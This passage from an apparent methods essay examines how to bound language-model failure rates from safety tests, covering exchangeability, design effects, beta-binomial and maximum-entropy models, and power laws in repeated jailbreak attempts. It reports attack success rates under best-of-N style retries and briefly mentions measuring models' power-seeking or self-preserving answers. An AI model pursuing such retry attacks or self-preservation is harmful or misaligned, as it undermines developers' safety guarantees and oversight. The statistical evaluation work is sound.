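The 100% follows from the first reader's beliefs, which allow a prior that puts the whole 90% on a failure rate of zero. One failure rules that rate out, and all the remaining probability lies on a rate that can be as close to 100% as we like. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reject the complaint that this result is too conservative. In their view, it shows that the stated beliefs are too weak to exclude even a very unfavourable claim. To exclude it, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, which the second reader has.

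Salako and Muhammad also show how much a complete prior can contribute unnoticed. With a flat prior for the failure rate, 4,602 successes without a failure give a 99% chance of succeeding on all of the next 46 tries. When they kept only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst case for everything else, the number of successes required rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. The exact shape of the flat prior, which few assessors could defend, had replaced about nine tenths of the necessary testing.

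### The limits of testing

Some levels of reliability are too high for any practical test to confirm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. If an assessor starts with no strong beliefs and software runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. Similarly, after 10,000 clean outputs, a reader with a flat prior should expect even odds that the next 10,000 will also be clean. A model that answers a million queries a day produces 10,000 outputs in under 15 minutes.

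Strong prior beliefs can compensate for missing evidence, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours must already have given it a 46% chance before the test. They attribute the problem to a "paucity of evidence" that better statistical methods cannot remedy. If they are right, no method of choosing a distribution can remedy it, and maximum entropy only makes the lack of evidence harder to see.

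Computing has since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in the follow-up *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now allows far longer tests. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the procedure that judges the results is reliable. For language models, that procedure is usually an automated grader. If it misses one failure in five, using it to grade a million more outputs will not reveal the error. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the whole framework to language models and concludes that a benchmark score alone does not establish reliability in use, partly because benchmarks favour difficult prompts over typical ones.

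### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Critics of this approach object that a range from 0 to 4.7% seems to offer little help to people who have to make decisions. The range also does not distinguish between models with different averages. A second model with an average of 0.0075 over 100 outputs would have the same upper limit, because a single failure graded 0.75 could account for its whole total. Anyone who acts on the upper limit is in effect choosing a single number, as a user of maximum entropy does.

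Part of the answer is that a decision rarely requires an exact failure rate, only knowing whether the rate is above or below some threshold. A business that can tolerate failures in 5% of outputs can accept the model in the running example, at least for prompts like those in the test. A business that can tolerate only one failure in a million would need more evidence before accepting it. The maximum-entropy figure of one in 17,600 would mislead a business with a threshold of one in 1,000 into thinking that the test had settled the matter.

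A wide bound can also lead people to change the system around the software. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed its protection software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The assessors reviewed the whole plant's safety and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence. If the experts had settled on a best guess below one in 10,000, nobody would have had a reason to do that review.

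Bounds can also guide a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving vehicles that limits early use to what the conservative bound supports, then expands it as safe operation tightens the bound. When a bound is wide because it allows for absurd priors, assessors can exclude those priors. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (2016) does this and obtains figures that its authors consider potentially useful, though they do not claim that their inputs are realistic.

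These replies do not cover the case where the threshold lies inside the range and no more evidence is available. The bounds then do not determine the decision. Acting on the upper limit becomes a policy about which mistake would be worse, and it can be a poor one when refusing a good model also does harm. Someone in this position may reasonably use a prior if they disclose it and show how much the answer depends on it.

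Often, though, the developer already has more evidence. If the developer in the running example reported that none of the 100 outputs was a failure, the 95% limit would fall from 4.7% to 3.0%, and the second reader's worst case would fall from 2.4% to 0.10%.

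## Whether a model's sampled outputs are exchangeable

The confidence limits in the previous section assume that outputs are independent, whereas the full probability models presented before them assume only that outputs are exchangeable. Whether either assumption holds depends largely on how the developer collected the outputs, which can't be determined from a published average.

A language model's outputs can be correlated and still be exchangeable, because exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes. For example, any two tosses of the earlier coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time have a correlation of 0.36. In any endless exchangeable series of passes and failures, every pair of results has the same correlation, and it is never negative. Correlation counts against exchangeability only if it is stronger for some pairs than for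 others.

### Three ways to collect outputs

If a tester sends the same prompt 100 times, and the software makes a fresh random draw each time with the same settings, the outputs are independent given that prompt's failure rate. They are therefore exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant. With more samples, the share of failures approaches that prompt's failure rate, which may be very different from the rate for other prompts.

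Another tester might choose 100 prompts at random from the stated distribution and take one output from each. Some prompts are riskier than others, but a risky prompt is as likely to come first as last, so these results are exchangeable too. As the number of prompts grows, the share of failures approaches the failure rate over the whole distribution.

Many tests combine the two methods by drawing several outputs from each of several prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, and that a test has two prompts with two outputs each. The sequence failure, failure, pass, pass has probability 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%. The sequence failure, pass, failure, pass has as many failures but is impossible, because each prompt would have to both fail and pass. The sequence is only partially exchangeable, because swapping results from different prompts can change its probability,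 while swapping results from the same prompt never does.

Deleting the prompt labels and shuffling the results makes them exchangeable with one another, but this doesn't help predict the next output. If that output comes from a new prompt, it isn't exchangeable with the shuffled results, because many of them share prompts with each other and none shares a prompt with it.

In some tests, even the outputs for a single prompt are not all exchangeable. Larsen's 20 outputs per prompt came from four temperatures, so only those at the same temperature are exchangeable. If an attacker uses each reply to improve the next attempt, the order matters because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

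### De Finetti's partial exchangeability

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) recounts the example of two coins that de Finetti used to introduce partial exchangeability in the 1930s. If the coins look identical, we might treat all their tosses as one exchangeable series. If they are completely different, we learn nothing about one coin from tosses of the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one coin should still influence our predictions for the other, but less than its own tosses do. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) describes ordinary exchangeability as the special case in which we ignore which group each result came from.

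De Finetti's theorem extends to this situation. Suppose there are M prompts, and prompt c has k_c failures in m_c outputs. If the series for each prompt could continue indefinitely, the probability of a particular set of results is

P(results) = ∫ Π q_c^k_c × (1 − q_c)^(m_c − k_c) × p(q₁, …, q_M) dq,

where the product runs over the prompts. Each prompt has its own unknown failure rate q_c, and the mixing distribution p covers all M rates jointly. Any connection between the prompts has to come from p. If p makes the rates independent, failures on one prompt are no evidence about another.

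When the tester chose the prompts at random, the prompts are also exchangeable, so the theorem applies a second time. The per-prompt failure rates q_c are then independent draws from an unknown distribution g, and each rate generates the outputs for its prompt. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) connects such two-level, or hierarchical, models to an exchangeable collection of exchangeable sequences. We need a tested prompt's own rate to predict another of its outputs, and the average of g to predict an output from a new prompt.

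The second application fails if the labels carry information. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* gives the example of a clinical trial in several hospitals. The hospitals may be exchangeable if they all give the same treatment, but if they give different doses, those with similar doses should have similar results. Likewise, a model of a test that mixes ordinary questions with several kinds of attack should let the failure rate depend on the kind of prompt.

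### A clean test of 100 prompts

Suppose a developer samples 100 outputs for each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, and none of the 10,000 outputs is a failure. If all the outputs were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. But if each prompt either always fails or never fails, outputs after the first for each prompt add no information. The sample size is then effectively 100, and the limit is about 3%.

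The 3% limit is valid no matter how failures are spread over the prompts, because a reader can use only the first output from each prompt, which leaves 100 independent results.

The 0.03% limit is also valid, but only for the average failure rate of the 100 tested prompts, q̄. Given those prompts, the probability of a clean test is the product of (1 − q_c)¹⁰⁰ over them, which is never greater than (1 − q̄)^10,000. So we can be 95% confident that q̄ is below 0.03%, even if the prompts differ widely. A business that will use only those 100 prompts can rely on this figure. If its customers write their own prompts, it needs a limit for the whole distribution.

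For the running example, the previous section gave a limit of 4.7%, based on 100 independent outputs with at most one failure. Suppose the developer instead drew five outputs from each of 20 prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never fails. Failures would then come in groups of five, so at most one failure means none, and the limit for 20 clean prompts is about 14%. A reader who doesn't know which design the developer used cannot choose between the two limits.

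### The design effect

Most prompts probably lie between these extremes, and the intra-cluster correlation ρ measures where. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and let μ be the failure rate. Each result then has a variance of μ(1 − μ). Two outputs from the same prompt both fail with a probability equal to the average of q², so their covariance is the average of q² minus μ². That is the variance of q across prompts, and dividing by the variance of one result gives

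ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ)).

The correlation ρ between failures on the same prompt is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt always or never fails. After one failure, the chance that the same prompt fails again is μ + ρ(1 − μ), where μ is the average failure rate. This is close to ρ when failures are rare, so a tester can get a rough estimate of ρ by running the failed prompts again.

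Now take M prompts with m outputs each, for a total of N = Mm. The variance of the sum of the results contains N variances, plus one covariance for each ordered pair of outputs from the same prompt. There are N(m − 1) such pairs. Dividing by N² gives

Var(share of failures) = μ(1 − μ)/N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. It is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance. The effective sample size is

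N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

which approaches M/ρ as the number of draws per prompt grows. With 100 prompts and ρ at 0.5, even a million draws per prompt would be worth no more than 200 independent outputs. The study by Angell and colleagues used 313 prompts, so if ρ were 0.1, its three million outputs per model would be worth at most 3,130 for estimating the failure rate over all such prompts. They remain a very large sample for the 313 prompts themselves.

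Even a small correlation can matter when there are many draws per group. In the computer-use test described earlier, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 five times in 2,800 attempts, all in one of 14 scenarios. For each success, 4 of the other 199 attempts in that scenario also succeeded, or about 2%. The estimated ρ is therefore about 0.018 and the design effect about 4.6, so the 2,800 attempts are equivalent to about 600 independent ones. This estimate is very rough because all the successes came from a single scenario, but treating all 2,800 attempts as independent would be hard to justify.

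### The beta-binomial model

The design effect applies to the variance of an average. The probability of a clean test depends on the whole distribution of per-prompt failure rates. A common choice is the beta distribution, with density proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1). To obtain a failure rate of μ and a correlation of ρ, we set

a = μs and b = (1 − μ)s, with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

Averaging the binomial probability of k failures in m outputs over this distribution gives the beta-binomial model:

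P(k) = (m choose k) × B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. For k = 0, the formula reduces to the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. Raising it to the power of 100 gives the probability that all 100 prompts in our example come out clean. The table shows the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%, with the limiting cases for ρ = 0 and ρ = 1.

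| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit after 10,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 0.58% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The rule of three is inaccurate when applied to the effective sample size. For ρ = 0.5, it gives 3/198, or 1.5%, more than twice the beta-binomial limit. Repeated draws are more likely to expose a prompt that fails occasionally than the design effect implies.

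The table also depends on per-prompt rates following a beta distribution. A different distribution, perhaps one with a heavier tail, can give a different limit for the same μ and ρ. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because there is no clustering to measure. The tester has to take ρ from other tests and assume that it applies to this one.

### Measured dependence

Benchmarks often contain prompts that resemble one another. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted prompts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and tested whether the embeddings formed clusters. Their measure of clustering is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks scored above 0.6.

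Prompts with similar wording can have different failure rates, so the researchers also ran four sets of attack prompts on two small models, with 25 repetitions. They fitted a statistical model that groups similar prompts and infers the number of groups from the results. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6 relative to the number of groups. The method assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

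The corrected intervals are sometimes narrower than the standard ones, even though the method finds fewer independent samples. In one case the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The corrected interval applies only to the average over the groups already in the benchmark, much as the 0.03% limit applied only to the tested prompts. It doesn't account for kinds of attack that the benchmark lacks.

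Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a model's score varies when many problems come from few sources. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that turns each of its templates for school mathematics problems into many versions. Over repeated samples of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from only 10. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent stayed about the same width, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

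Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for problems from the same template. The design effect therefore predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. On problems set aside for checking, it grew by a factor of 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, and when Qiu allowed for the limited number available, the predicted factor rose to 3.49.

Other sources matter much less. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software, ρ was about 0.037 for tasks from the same project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Neither benchmark measures safety, so these values of ρ do not apply directly to harmful outputs. But they differ by a factor of 20, so it is risky to assume a typical value.

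Qiu also studied the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts at a problem. Widening the intervals by the design effect worked well for single attempts, but for 16 attempts with 10 templates, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 76% of the time. A safety tester estimating the chance of at least one failure in many tries does the same kind of calculation and can't assume that the standard correction is enough.

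Repeated grading adds another level of dependence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions. On the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgements were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even unlimited repetition could not raise that number above 2.

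Ignoring this correlation made the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers miss the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial version of the model raised coverage to 90% on the balanced benchmark.

Switching to a different grader can change a result more than rerunning the same one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed automated safety ratings of 141 responses from four commercial models. Differences in overall strictness between the three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated ratings accounted for less than 0.5%.

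A lenient grader doesn't make results any less exchangeable, because its leniency affects every output, as a coin's bias affects every toss. A longer test with the same grader therefore gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate by that grader's standard, but it doesn't show what a stricter grader would have found. Messing's analysis also assumes that repeated calls and reworded instructions are exchangeable, and it requires testers to keep the task, content and answer format the same in every wording.

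### The Claude 2 test

In its 2023 test of Claude 2, described earlier, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts but did not mention the five draws. It is an early example of a summary from which readers can't work out the failure rate per output.

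If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the missing information is essentially the value of ρ. The failure rate per response was then about 0.24% if failures did not cluster and 1.2% if ρ was 1. Sampling error widens this range. The 95% upper limit for the share of prompts that would be flagged is about 2.8%, which corresponds to a limit per response of 0.56% if responses are independent and 2.8% if each prompt always or never fails.

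Maximum entropy gives a single estimate here only by supplying a value of ρ. Five responses have 31 possible patterns with at least one failure. With a uniform reference distribution, maximum entropy makes all 31 equally probable, and any given response is a failure in 16 of them. The estimated failure rate per response is therefore 1.22% × 16/31, or 0.63%. In 8 of those 16 patterns, any other given response is also a failure, so the estimate implies that a prompt that has just failed has a 50% chance of failing again. Nothing in the published result supports this. Anthropic could have resolved the question by publishing four more numbers, the count of bad responses out of five for each flagged prompt.

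### Adding the correlation as a constraint

Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that the rule should not be blamed for information it never received. If we know that outputs from the same prompt are correlated, we should add the correlation as a second constraint. For m outputs from one prompt and a uniform reference distribution over sequences, the rule then gives

P(k failures) ∝ (m choose k) × exp(αk + βk²).

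The k² term appears because fixing the correlation between pairs is equivalent to fixing the average of k². The average failure rate and the correlation together determine the multipliers α and β. This is a pairwise maximum-entropy model because the constraints concern only single outputs and pairs. Its outputs are no longer independent, which answers the objection that maximum entropy can't represent correlated outputs.

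The distribution it produces can be strange, however. Suppose there are 100 outputs per prompt, the failure rate is 1%, and ρ is 0.1. Solving numerically gives α ≈ −4.84 and β ≈ 0.048, and the failure counts form two separate peaks. About 999 prompts in 1,000 average 0.9 failures in 100 outputs. The remaining one in 1,000 averages about 99 failures, and there is practically nothing in between. The beta-binomial model with the same failure rate and correlation gives very different results:

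| Model | Prompts with no failures in 100 outputs | Prompts with more than 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 37% | practically none |
| Pairwise maximum entropy | 42% | about 1 in 980 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 79% | about 1 in 16,000 |

The second peak's position comes from the uniform reference distribution, which treats passes and failures symmetrically. When m is large and the distribution has two peaks, they are almost mirror images. Most prompts here pass about 99% of the time, so the exceptional ones fail about 99% of the time. The rule would place the second peak there whether or not such prompts exist, though some language models may have them, for example because a particular attack works almost every time.

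Neuroscientists have tested pairwise models on real data, with neurons in place of outputs and firing in place of failure. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, found that such models captured about 90% of the correlation structure in groups of ten retinal cells. But Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that a good fit is almost guaranteed in small groups of cells that rarely fire, because three or more such cells seldom fire together, which leaves little for a pairwise model to get wrong. A good fit in small groups is therefore weak evidence that a pairwise model will fit large ones.

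In *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models*, Rostami, Porta Mana and colleagues (2017) studied a larger group, 159 neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex. The pairwise model predicted a second peak at high activity, with much of the population firing at once, which they considered biologically unrealistic.

Safety testers could make the same mistake. With five outputs per prompt and rare failures, a pairwise model would probably fit well, but that would be little reason to trust its predictions for 100 or 1,000 outputs. To check those predictions, a tester needs to draw that many outputs for at least some prompts and look at the distribution of failure counts.

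### Assessing reliability without independent tests

An assessor may suspect that results are correlated without knowing how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. They use a model in which each result can depend on the one before it. The failure rate is x, and the probability that a failure follows a failure is λ. For x to stay constant over time, the probability that a failure follows a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability of n successes in a row is therefore

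(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the results are independent and this probability is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every result repeats the first, so the probability is 1 − x however long the test is. Software that fails on one demand in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

The assessor states a prior for x and a probability that the results are positively correlated. The method then finds the joint prior for x and λ that gives the least confidence that the failure rate meets the requirement. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with a required rate of at most 10⁻⁴ and three different priors, each with a 5% chance of positive correlation and a 5% chance of negative correlation. In every case, confidence rose as successes accumulated, peaked and then fell. They prove that confidence tends to zero whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive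 correlation. The possibility of negative correlation had no visible effect.

A simplified example explains how success can reduce confidence. Suppose a reader considers three possibilities before a test:

- Outputs are independent and the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ (60% probability).
- Outputs are independent and the failure rate is 10⁻³ (35%).
- The failure rate is 10⁻³, but all outputs in a test pass or fail together (5%).

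Only the first meets the required rate of 10⁻⁴. Bayes' theorem gives the reader's confidence in it after a clean test:

| Clean outputs | Confidence that the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% |

The first few thousand outputs without a failure mostly rule out independent failures at the higher rate. After 100,000 outputs without a failure, the reader concludes that the outputs were not independent, because that many independent outputs should contain about ten failures even at a rate of 10⁻⁴.

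A reader could also conclude that the failure rate is far below 10⁻⁴, but this example leaves out that possibility. Giving such rates some probability delays the fall in confidence. Salako and Zhao report preliminary evidence that conservative and ordinary assessments agree much better when the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. That assumption suits a language model less well than a simple program.

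Exchangeability does not rule out strong correlation between results. When λ is 1, every sequence is either all passes or all failures, so reordering it changes nothing and the results are exchangeable. The reader cannot determine how strong the correlation is from more outputs of the same kind.

Salako and Zhao mention that unreliable software could produce a long run of successes because the test cases are unusually easy or because the procedure that judges the results misses failures. For a language model, a tester can check for missed failures by giving the grader outputs that people have already identified as harmful. If the grader catches them, a long run with no recorded failures is better evidence of a low failure rate.

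## Whether the average determines the tail

The earlier comparison of two models with the same failure rate can be extended to a third. Suppose all three have a failure rate of exactly 0.001 on the same distribution of prompts, but their failures fall on the prompts in different ways:

- In the even model, every prompt has a per-prompt failure rate of 0.001.
- In the concentrated model, one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do.
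- In the maximum-entropy model, the per-prompt rates q have the density that maximum entropy selects for an average of 0.001 with a uniform reference distribution. This density is very close to 1,000 × exp(−1,000q).

Someone picks a prompt at random and draws several outputs to it. The chance of at least one failure is:

| Draws | Even | Concentrated | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
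| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 91% |

If every output comes from a new random prompt, the average determines the chance of seeing a failure. For any of the three models, 1,000 such outputs have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The spread matters when many people send the same prompt or when an attacker keeps retrying.

It also affects how well a test can measure the average. If a developer tests the concentrated model on 100 random prompts, there is a 90% chance that the test includes no failing prompts and the published failure rate is zero. If the test includes one failing prompt, the published rate will be 1%, ten times too high.

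Real models with similar headline results can also differ under repeated sampling. When Angell and colleagues took one greedy output per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B failed on the same number of prompts. Across 10,000 draws, Qwen failed at least once on 63.9% of the prompts and Llama on 74.0%. The greedy results alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

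Two groups of researchers noticed a regularity in what happens as the number of draws grows. Brown and colleagues (2024) gave models many attempts at each of a set of mathematical problems, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) made many attempts to get harmful answers to each of a set of prompts. Both took the average chance of at least one success in k attempts and found that its negative logarithm fell roughly as a × k^(−b), a power law. (In the second case, the attacker's success is the model's failure.)

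This is surprising because a single prompt doesn't follow a power law. If a prompt has failure rate q, the chance of no failure in k draws is (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, faster than any power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall for individual prompts and traced the power law to the spread of rates across prompts.

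Let g(q) be the density of per-prompt failure rates. The share of prompts that have not yet failed after k draws is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − q)ᵏ g(q) dq.

When U(k) is small, it nearly equals the negative logarithm that the earlier studies plotted. For large k, only prompts with q of about 1/k or less contribute much to the integral, because the others have almost certainly failed already. In that range (1 − q)ᵏ is close to exp(−kq). Now suppose that g(q) behaves like C × q^(b − 1) near zero. Substituting u = kq gives

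U(k) ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) exp(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues also covers the other direction. Under mild regularity conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density behaves like q^(b − 1) near zero.

A small b means that many prompts have failure rates very close to zero. Each of these prompts will eventually fail, but so many of them take a long time that U(k) falls slowly. The even model has no prompts near zero, so its U(k) falls exponentially. In the concentrated model, U(k) stays at 99.9% forever. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no appreciable share of prompts have a failure rate of exactly zero.

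### Maximum entropy and the exponent

The maximum-entropy density for a rate q with a known average is the continuous Bernoulli distribution. It is usually written as proportional to θ^q × (1 − θ)^(1 − q), with θ between 0 and 1. This equals (1 − θ) × (θ/(1 − θ))^q, which is an exponential function of q, the form given by the general maximum-entropy formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues work out this case for θ below one half, which corresponds to averages below one half, and find an exponent of exactly 1. They also show that any continuous density with a positive value at q = 0 gives the same exponent, so the published average does not affect it. For large k, U(k) is about 1,000/k if the average is 0.001 and about 100/k if it is 0.01. Publishing the variance of the per-prompt rates as well would not change the exponent, because the density would become the exponential of a quadratic in q, which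 is still positive at zero.

The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to real data are much lower:

| Data | Models | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| 128 mathematical problems | seven Pythia models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.194 to 0.370 |
| 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, text attacks | six commercial models | 0.256 to 0.492 |
| The same harmful prompts | Llama 3 8B | no power law |

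For OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, the fitted curve has a = 3.639 and b = 0.395, which implies that a single attempt succeeds 2.6% of the time on average. Under this curve, 45% of prompts remain unbroken after 100 attempts each, and 9% after 10,000. Someone who knew only the 2.6% average and used maximum entropy would predict 27% and 0.4%, respectively. Maximum entropy is cautious about retries here, since it predicts that persistent attackers will break nearly every prompt, but it would badly mislead a developer who wanted to know how many prompts hold up.

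There are reasons to doubt that exponents of 0.2 to 0.5 hold universally. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose items with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that form neat patterns. They acknowledge that the attempts on harmful prompts were not strictly independent. Hughes and colleagues drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Every prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B within that budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to produce a power law. Any finite list of prompts on which the model can fail must also eventually show an exponential fall instead of a power law, once only the most resistant prompt is left, so a fitted exponent describes only a range of k.

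Defenders of maximum entropy can accommodate these results by changing the reference distribution. If the reference is proportional to q^(b − 1) instead of uniform, the maximum-entropy density is proportional to q^(b − 1) × exp(−λq), and the exponent is b. Adding the average of log q as a second constraint has a similar effect, because it multiplies the density by a power of q. With b at 0.35 and the average still at 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is 38% instead of 50% in 1,000 draws, and 69% instead of 91% in 10,000. These are probably better estimates for language models, but the improvement comes from the value of b, which someone had to measure by repeated sampling.

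How much repeated sampling this takes depends on how far ahead one wants to look. A tester who has drawn n outputs to a prompt and found c failures can estimate the chance of at least one failure in k draws, for any k up to n, as

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

This is the chance that k outputs picked at random from the n include a failure. It needs no assumption about the spread of rates, and averaging it over the prompts gives an unbiased estimate for the whole set. For k larger than n, the tester has to assume a shape for the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a flexible family of densities to the failure counts, including the number of prompts that never failed, and calculate the power law from the fitted density. On simulated data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a straight line to the curve.

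### Extrapolating from the highest rates

The exponent depends on the prompts that fail least. Before releasing a model, a developer usually worries more about the prompts that fail most, and about whether deployment will bring worse ones than the test did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast this from small tests. They estimate a failure rate for every test prompt, even if the prompt has never produced a failure, and convert it to a score,

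ψ = −log(−log q).

The score rises with q. It is about −2.6 for a rate of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. The researchers fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.)

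On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest rate by a constant factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the line predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a rate above 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a rate above 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one output each would probably have found no failures.

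Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The Gumbel family is the one whose tail makes log S a straight line. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to language models or how large a test must be. The researchers expect the Gumbel family by analogy with the way models improve during training. That analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on its results.

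For their main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. Estimating so many failure rates by sampling would have taken a great deal of computation, so they computed the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, which takes a single pass through the model. They then fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with the results for much larger sets.

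As a baseline, they used a log-normal method that draws on all the test scores and assumes the scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation observed in the test. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the worst prompt | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
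| Share of prompts above a high failure rate, from 100 test prompts | 0.84 (7) | 3.31 (2,000) |
| The same, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 (6) | 4.04 (11,000) |
| Chance of at least one failure, one output per prompt | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (320) |

The log-normal method underestimated the rate for the worst prompt in 72% of cases, and the Gumbel-tail method did so in 34%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

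Even the better method has a large average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts for the worst prompt were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually fairly close but sometimes very wrong, as one might expect when fitting a line to ten points.

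The two methods also fail for different reasons. When the researchers averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the Gumbel-tail error for the share of dangerous prompts fell by half, to about 0.4, so much of that error came from chance in which prompts each test set contained. The log-normal error stayed above 3, so it came mostly from the assumed shape of the distribution, and more prompts would not have fixed it.

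A smaller experiment came closer to the quantity that matters. For 10,000 prompts, the researchers drew 100 to 500 actual outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key word. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Another experiment varied the system prompt and measured how often a model chose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The Gumbel-tail method again did better on single questions (0.06 against 0.12), but the two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure.

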